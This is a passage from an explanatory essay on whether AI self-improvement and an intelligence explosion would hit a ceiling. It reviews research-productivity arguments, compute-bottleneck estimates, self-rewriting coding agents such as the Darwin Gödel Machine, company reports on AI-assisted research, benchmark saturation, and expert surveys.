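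Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, so progress that reaches infinity when measured in odds also reaches it in Elo. But progress can be faster than exponential in odds and not in Elo. The share of games won can't exceed 100 percent, so it has to level off even if the program keeps improving, and that plateau shows only that measuring further progress requires a stronger opponent.

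For self-improvement, a natural measure of a system is how much it speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Cunningham and colleagues do something like this with Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has recently made it 9 percent more productive, though they think this figure has been rising.

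Even an accurate figure above the threshold wouldn't show where capabilities stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues note that if model capabilities had a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could still accelerate while capabilities did not. Developers could then build the same system ever more cheaply.

### Can we argue for limits in advance?

General knowledge about research and computing might reveal a ceiling even if early data can't. The philosopher David Thorstad uses such knowledge to argue against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided strong enough evidence, though he doesn't claim it is physically impossible.

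Much of Thorstad's argument is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that remain are the hard ones to catch. A more intelligent researcher would face this difficulty too, because it comes from which ideas are left to find.

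He also expects bottlenecks. If we could make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power plants takes time, and he doubts that anyone could make every such step thousands of times more efficient overnight.

These are good reasons to expect an explosion to be slower than its supporters think, but weaker reasons to expect a low ceiling. Chips kept improving exponentially for decades while the research got harder, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. AI that supplied its own researchers might keep improving this way if λ is greater than β. Ord observes that even a process that runs only ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

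Thorstad's last argument is about how computing power translates into intelligence. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The choice of scale weakens this argument, since a linear gain in Elo rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. But the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad fairly asks anyone who prefers the steeper scale to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and why such an increase should make them that much better at designing AI.

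Thorstad also criticizes an argument Chalmers gave for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote that the seemingly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high. His own figures for drugs and chips have a milder form of the same problem. They cover several decades in more than one field, so they are better evidence than a single example, but they also come from a limited period.

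### Data and hardware as limits

Sebastian Benthall of the University of California, Berkeley tried to identify what would stop a self-improving program. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system works on itself, the effort rises with its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Benthall considers what happens if recalcitrance rises with intelligence too. A system that becomes twice as intelligent then puts in about twice the effort, but improving it is also about twice as hard, so its intelligence grows linearly.

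To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, he looks at prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence in any field. He assumes that a system predicts by starting with some beliefs and updating them as data come in. Such a system could improve in four ways.

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but no system can do better than perfect accuracy.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
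- It could start with better beliefs. Benthall argues that it can't do this intelligently, because any good reason to change its starting beliefs would itself have to come from data.
- It could get better data. He sees no fixed limit here, but the system would have to go out into the world and collect the data.

Benthall concludes that a program can't get very far by rewriting its own code, and that it would mainly need faster hardware and more informative data. He accepts that the argument isn't decisive.

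He is right that perfect reasoning can't replace missing data, as the example of the biased coin showed, but that doesn't mean the limit is close. Perfectly accurate updating is far beyond any real computer for most interesting problems, so programs rely on approximations, and nobody knows how much better these could get. Forethought estimated that software could improve by many orders of magnitude, though with great uncertainty. For some tasks, a program can also generate useful data without collecting it from the world, as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself.

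### Diminishing returns with no limit

Each improvement can be smaller than the last without the total having a limit. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, made this point in reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had argued that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stayed bounded. Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time works like this. But in the series

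1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

the terms keep shrinking and the total still passes every number eventually. Yampolskiy adds that a system's discoveries might also become more valuable as it improves, in which case returns wouldn't diminish at all.

The mathematics is correct and the series has no limit, but it grows so slowly that self-improvement following it would have a limit in practice. The total needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ terms to pass 100. If each term were a round of improvement that took one day, reaching 10 would take 34 years, and reaching 100 would take far longer than the age of the universe.

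We also couldn't tell from early results whether the total has a limit. If we replace each 1/n with 1/n^1.01, the total never exceeds 101. Yet over the first ten rounds, the gains in each round differ by at most about 2 percent, well within the 5 percent error of the logistic example.

Yampolskiy accepts that intelligence has physical limits but thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice. He grants that nobody has shown that a system better than people at AI research could keep improving its successors, and he considers this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion.

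### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, they might get around the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Tadepalli's estimates don't settle which is more likely, because his model leaves out the computing power used in experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer the answer from the past behavior of AI companies.

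Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers' wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, and an explosion is possible if λ is greater than β. When σ is below 1, the supply of computing power limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

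They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analyzed them in two ways. When they counted the total computing power available for research, σ was 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

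Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per researcher, as if they were replacing researchers with it. But the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Which analysis is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If AI researchers became steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the bottleneck would ease.

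The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-size experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently, and the lower figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could be on either side of 1.

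Even if the pessimistic estimate is right, it doesn't imply a ceiling on capability. With a fixed supply of chips, research effort would stop growing, but researchers would still make discoveries, so capability would keep growing at a falling percentage rate, as in the standard equation with r below 1. Growth would speed up again if companies bought more chips.

### Why a plateau in one paradigm doesn't show a ceiling for all

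In April 1939, a German Messerschmitt set a speed record of 469 miles per hour for planes with piston engines. The record stood for 30 years, until another piston-engine plane beat it by about 3 percent. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, so these planes were close to a limit. But jets have no propeller, and in 1976 one of them flew at 2,193 miles per hour. Someone who had fitted a curve to the speeds of propeller planes could have estimated their ceiling fairly well and still underestimated the top speed of aircraft in general by a factor of more than four.

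AI could follow the same pattern. If today's neural networks stopped improving, the plateau might reflect a limit of neural networks, or of one way of training them. Ord gives a possible example. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. In fields where a computer can't check the answers, such as judging whether an essay is profound, performance may level off even with unlimited computing power. This would be a limit of the training method. People learn to judge essays without automatic checking, so other methods exist.

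We can't assume a better paradigm will always turn up in time, though. Nobody can say in advance what the next one will be, for the reasons Popper gave. And people don't always use a better paradigm once they have it. Airliners haven't become faster since the 1960s, apart from a few supersonic models such as Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound until 2003. Most airlines decided the extra speed wasn't worth the fuel. For similar reasons, AI progress could level off well below what developers know how to build.

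To learn about other systems from a plateau, we need to know what caused it. If the cause is specific to one design, as with propellers, the plateau is poor evidence about other designs. If very different designs all stop at the same level, they probably share a cause, such as the gaps in the data that held back the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge. We still wouldn't know what a system with better data could do.

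## Measurements of AI systems that improve AI systems

Researchers have tried to build self-improving programs since the 1950s, and most of the early ones soon stopped improving. Some recent systems have done better, and AI companies now publish figures on the share of their research that AI does. These measurements show how far self-improvement has gone, but they give little evidence about where it will stop.

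### Early programs that ran out of steam

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among the topics to study. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews the disappointing half-century that followed. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had chosen, and more general programs gained new abilities only when someone programmed them in.

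Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest. AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and made new ones by slightly changing the short programs that defined them. It found prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped finding much of interest. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change the rules it used to make discoveries, but it too stopped making progress. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM's concepts were written in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful concept, but as the programs got longer, most changes produced nonsense.

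Some researchers concluded that no machine could keep improving itself indefinitely, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agrees that many programs have stopped improving but asks whether all possible programs must. There might be some level of capability above which a program can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as smart as a chimpanzee, so they are below that level. If AM and Eurisko were below it too, their failure is poor evidence about systems above it.

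Hall thinks individual people may fall just short of this level but the scientific community has reached it, because he sees no upper bound on what science can learn. This is weak evidence, like Deutsch's appeal to scientific progress, because science may still reach a bound later.

There may also be no fixed level of capability at which AI improvements start to amplify each other. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, this starts when the feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. That can happen at any level, and the amplification can end if research gets harder.

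Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, and most recent experiments on self-improvement rely on it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would be an improvement. In practice, such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests its changes instead.

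The system consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a "scaffold", ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. Each round of self-improvement produces a new scaffold but leaves the model unchanged.

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favors agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
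3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The most promising agents attempt another 140.
4. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The changes were the kind a human programmer might make. For example, the agents learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and to try several solutions and pick the best.

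Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents had also become better at improving agents by running a version in which the original agent wrote every change. This version made progress at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence of real feedback, since the full system differed only in letting improved agents write the later changes.

The archive also mattered, because without it each agent had to build on the latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. By keeping many versions, the system could get past local maxima of the kind Chalmers described.

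Nobody knows whether the scores would have kept rising after round 80, because a single run took about two weeks and cost a lot. But the evolved scaffold could exceed 50 percent with a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, while the original scaffold solved only 19 percent with the same model.

One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which agent to modify based on the performance of both the agent and its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method but gave each agent more evidence about its faults. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, since a mistake it makes on both is more likely to be a real weakness than bad luck. It can also compare its failure on a task with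 another agent's attempt at the same task.

Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same small language model, starting agent and budget of 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The agents in the last two rows had evolved on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, and had no chance to adapt to the new tests.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
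|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The first row used 60 tasks, so the newer system's lead of 5 percentage points is only three tasks and could easily be luck. Its lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks, which is harder to dismiss, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeat runs. The last two rows show why a rising score can mislead. The older system improved greatly on the test it evolved on, but hardly any of that improvement carried over to the other two tests.

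The starting agent in the first row solved 68.3 percent of the tasks before rewriting anything, more than the best agent of 2025 solved after 80 rounds. The two figures come from different numbers of tasks, but a better model seems to have helped more than the rewriting did. None of these systems trained a new model, which Zhang and colleagues left for later because it would take so much computing power. The experiments therefore cover only one part of the self-improvement loop, and a plateau in them would be evidence about scaffolds built around one model.

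### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers improve the models themselves partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. If this can create abilities that the original "base" model lacked, repeated training might greatly improve a system. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve.

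Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, and after training it solves A 80 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40 percent and the base model 3.5 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model can solve only A.

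Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, trained models usually did better on the first attempt, but base models could solve a wider range of problems when they had many attempts. They concluded that the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models.

Later in 2025, a team at Nvidia challenged this conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. Afterward it could solve some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the team also found that training did little or nothing to widen the range of problems the model could solve. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how long the model is trained and on which problems.

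*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training tends to get stuck. The model learns from its successes, so it learns nothing useful from a problem it never solves. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts each time the problem comes up, the problem must come up about 62,500 times, on average, to produce one success. The paper argues that a curriculum can take models beyond this boundary. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn and gradually becomes able to solve the harder ones.

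It's also unclear what it means for an ability to be "already present". A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that nobody has found yet. Similarly, a program that chooses chess moves at random could play a perfect game. With 30 legal moves on each turn, its chance of playing any particular series of 40 moves would be about 1 in 10⁵⁹. AlphaZero's training made good moves more likely, but it would be odd to say that the untrained program could already play chess well.

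AlphaZero always had wins to learn from because it played against itself, an opponent about as strong as it was. A fixed list of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the system's ability, so the system may have no successes to learn from.

Giving a model many attempts can also overstate its ability. If the answer to each problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 64 percent chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand to make sure it wasn't just guesswork. Even if they are right, the ceiling they found applies only to the training methods and base models they tested. A developer could still start from a better base model or choose problems differently.

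### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI companies have the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can rarely check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company runs whenever it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

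This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, because its engineers have probably already made the easier improvements to the code they use for large training runs. The possible speed-up on the test is also limited. If the test code started out using 1 percent of a chip's computing power, no rewrite could make the same calculations run more than 100 times as fast. Claude's 52-fold speed-up would then be more than half the maximum, and going beyond that maximum would require doing fewer calculations. A future plateau on this test might therefore show only that the code had little waste left to remove.

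Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

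People still choose most of the goals, so Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choices. It rated the choice of the best November 2025 model better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's choice better 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. They are more useful for comparing models.

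In another project, agents based on Claude looked for ways to use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored methods from 0 percent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the method didn't work as well on full-size models.

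In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. But the company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. It used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure, and people still supervise the work.

Bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes can reconcile these claims. A fourfold gain in speed would double the overall pace only if it applied to two-thirds of the work, and it doesn't apply to time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The writer Ramez Naam is also skeptical that an intelligence explosion is under way. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he cites OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat.

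Anthropic says progress could level off, perhaps because more data and computing power can't produce the judgment of a great researcher. It thinks this is unlikely, since every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve without bending. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because, as we saw with logistic growth, a curve may not bend noticeably until it is close to its ceiling.

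### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to estimate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They based their threshold, a 15 percent increase in research productivity per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on two estimates.

The first estimate is of how much progress extra research produces. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort, which includes computing power as well as people, have both been tripling each year. This suggests that progress would speed up by itself if doubling efficiency led to more than a doubling of research effort. The second estimate is that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For research effort to double over those 4.5 points, each point has to increase it by roughly 15 percent.

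To estimate the actual effect, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives a gain of 9 percent per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under 50 percent, well short of the 100 percent needed.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year once every part of training is included. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, research is about twice as effective, so effort has to rise by only about 39 percent per doubling of efficiency, and the feedback would already be strong enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, however, effort rises by about 22 percent per doubling, which is too little under either estimate of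 efficiency growth. In surveys by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, added in a note for METR (2026) that they had found many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

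A bottleneck could also reduce an intelligence explosion to what the paper calls a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the computing power for training, training can become at most twice as efficient. The early gains might look like the start of an explosion, but progress would slow until AI could help with the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip reaches 50 percent of the chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

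AI might also improve quickly at research but more slowly in fields where a computer can't check the answers, as in Ord's example of judging essays. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that, at least in the near term, progress will speed up only in easily checked fields such as programming and mathematics.

Computing power could impose another limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed more computing power than developers had, and capability would level off until developers got more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may exist because companies have been building ever larger models, so researchers have looked mainly for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped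 growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the computers they already had.

### When the test is the ceiling

METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task that a system can complete 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and then to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours.

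To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough to make it fail. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A system that could do 100 hours of work might therefore score about the same as one that could do 20. A graph of these results would seem to level off even though the systems were still improving.

When AI systems solve nearly everything on a test, their scores, like the share of games won in chess, can no longer distinguish them from much better systems. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 percent of the time on a test called CORE-Bench. Fifteen months later, they scored close to 100 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch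 AI declared the tier saturated.

Results like these put a lower bound on what AI can achieve, provided the answers weren't in the system's training data. A failure alone doesn't establish an upper bound, because another system might succeed, or the same system might succeed with better tools. Before applying any system's limit to all others, we would have to show that they share its cause.

An AI system's performance can depend heavily on its tools. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which AI systems have to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. The foundation used two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's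 working information. Someone who saw only the first score might have mistaken it for the model's limit.

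## Putting probabilities on an unknown ceiling

Nobody has measured where self-improvement would stop, but governments and AI companies already have to make plans that depend on the answer. They can give each possible answer a probability, which measures how confident they are in it. A geologist does much the same when estimating a 30 percent chance of oil under a field, but can use drilling records from hundreds of similar fields. We have no records of earlier intelligence explosions, so our estimates depend far more on the belief we start with, which statisticians call a prior.

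### How much the starting belief matters

Suppose we judge a system by how many steps it completes per mistake on a long job, such as a difficult proof. If the best human makes one mistake in 100 steps, a system that makes one in 1,000 is one order of magnitude better. We want to know how many orders of magnitude the ceiling is above the best human.

We also need an upper end for the range. One version of Forethought's note on physical limits gives 13 orders of magnitude for how much software could improve, rather than the 12 given earlier. We use this figure only to make the example concrete, because it measures effective compute rather than mistakes and starts from a hypothetical AI model rather than the best human.

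A flat prior gives each of the 13 orders of magnitude the same probability. Twelve of them are above the first, so the chance that the ceiling is more than one order above the best human is 12/13, or 92 percent. A more cautious person might put half of the probability below one order and spread the other half evenly between one and 13, which makes the chance 50 percent. Neither estimate uses any evidence yet, so the whole difference comes from the priors.

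Now suppose someone builds a system that passes two orders of magnitude. Both people have to rule out every ceiling below two and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent. Both then have their probability spread evenly from two to 13, with a median of 7.5, so they think the ceiling is as likely to be above 7.5 as below it. Previously, the median was 6.5 under the flat prior and 1 under the cautious one.

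They agree now only because both priors were flat above one order. Under a "halving" prior, each order of magnitude is half as likely as the one below it. Like the cautious prior, this prior puts the chance of a ceiling above one order at 50 percent. But its median rises to 3 orders after a system passes two, and to 6 after a system passes five. Someone who starts with this prior will always see an even chance that the ceiling is within one order of the latest record. Two people could therefore agree about the first order of magnitude, see the same evidence, and end up with medians that differ by a factor of about 30,000.

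### Why ignorance doesn't give us a prior

The usual defense of a flat prior is the principle of indifference, by which we should consider all possibilities equally likely if we have no reason to favor any of them. This works for a die, because we can count its six faces, but it works badly for a quantity that we can measure in more than one way.

We can describe the same ceiling in steps per mistake or in mistakes per step. If we treat every number of steps per mistake up to 10 trillion times the human figure as equally likely, there is a 90 percent chance that the ceiling is more than a trillion times the human figure. If we instead treat every mistake rate between zero and the human rate as equally likely, there is only a 10 percent chance that the ceiling is more than 10 times the human figure.

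| What we spread the probability evenly over | Chance that the ceiling is more than one order above the best human | Median ceiling, in orders | Median after a system passes two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude | 92 percent | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Steps per mistake | Almost 100 percent | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Mistakes per step | 10 percent | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Someone could choose any of these rows and claim to be assuming nothing.

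One advantage of spreading the probability over orders of magnitude is that it gives the same answer whether we count steps per mistake or mistakes per step, because ten times as many steps per mistake means a tenth as many mistakes per step. But the answer still depends on the top of the range. Raising it from 13 orders to 26 would increase the chance of a ceiling above one order from 92 to 96 percent and double the median to 13 orders.

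### An estimate of how far software could go

Davidson and Houlden make the most explicit attempt to put numbers on this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which estimates what would happen once AI can do all AI research. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume the company gets no more chips, so all further progress comes from better software. Their model has three main uncertain inputs.

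- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Their range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research are how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits is the room for better software described earlier, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

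They drew many random values from these ranges and calculated the result each time. They concluded that there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

The choice of scale also affects the estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns to research lie between 0.4 and 3.6, and they spread the probability evenly over ratios, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. This gives a 58 percent chance that progress speeds up at first. Spreading the probability evenly over the numbers themselves would have given 81 percent.

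The ceiling affects the results long before software gets close to it, because Davidson and Houlden assume that returns fall by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. If returns start at 1.2, they fall to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, and from then on progress slows. This happens after one order of magnitude if the ceiling is 6 orders away, and after 2.7 if it is 16 orders away. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption could be too aggressive or too conservative.

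The 60 and 20 percent figures are probabilities for how much progress happens in one year, not for the height of the ceiling, which is an input that Davidson and Houlden chose. Their lowest value for that height is six orders of magnitude, so none of their simulations has a ceiling just above the systems that start the explosion. We therefore can't use their results to estimate how likely a low ceiling is.

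To estimate the part of the range above human learning, 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, they asked people with relevant expertise to guess how large a gain each of several improvements, such as better data, could bring. They multiplied the guesses together, then lowered the top of the range because they might have counted some gains twice. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why one guess, a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, wasn't 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson agreed that this part was "especially ungrounded" and that the range should be much wider. Raising the top of that guess from 30 to 3 million would add five orders of magnitude to the upper limit.

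Davidson still thinks the estimate contains useful evidence. Anyone who expected the brain to be close to the best possible learner should be less confident of that after seeing a list of ways to improve on it, even if the size of each gain is a guess. A simple model also lets critics put in their own numbers. The commenter mainly worried that readers would mistake the detail for evidence, and this worry is justified for the estimated distance to the limits.

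Other researchers start from very different beliefs. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Bostrom, by contrast, finds it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

### What AI researchers say when asked

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them to imagine high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents then judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*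 (2022) reports the answers.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 percent | 25 percent of respondents | 20 percent of respondents |
| 21 to 40 percent | 24 percent | 26 percent |
| 41 to 60 percent | 22 percent | 21 percent |
| 61 to 80 percent | 17 percent | 26 percent |
| 81 to 100 percent | 12 percent | 7 percent |

The median answer both times was "about even chance", but only about a fifth of respondents chose it. The rest were spread widely on either side, so the median doesn't represent a consensus.

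Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the same median for 2023. They also asked how likely it was that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" after reaching high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within 30 years.

The answers don't measure headroom alone, because the full question counted a machine as vastly better if it was "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine no more skilled than a person would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much to run. And someone who gave a low probability might have expected a ceiling, slow progress or a ban on further research. None of these questions was about where improvement would stop.

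The answers about an explosion barely changed between 2016 and 2023, even though respondents came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. In 2016, they gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2023, by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that this date moved again, to 2042, in a survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents may have treated recent progress as evidence about the date but not about what would happen afterward. Or their answers about an explosion may have been rough impressions that new evidence barely affected.

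Forecasts based on rough impressions may be unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks, the date given a 50 percent chance was 2047, but it was 2116 when they asked about all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, because the two events seem nearly the same. They also note that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly.

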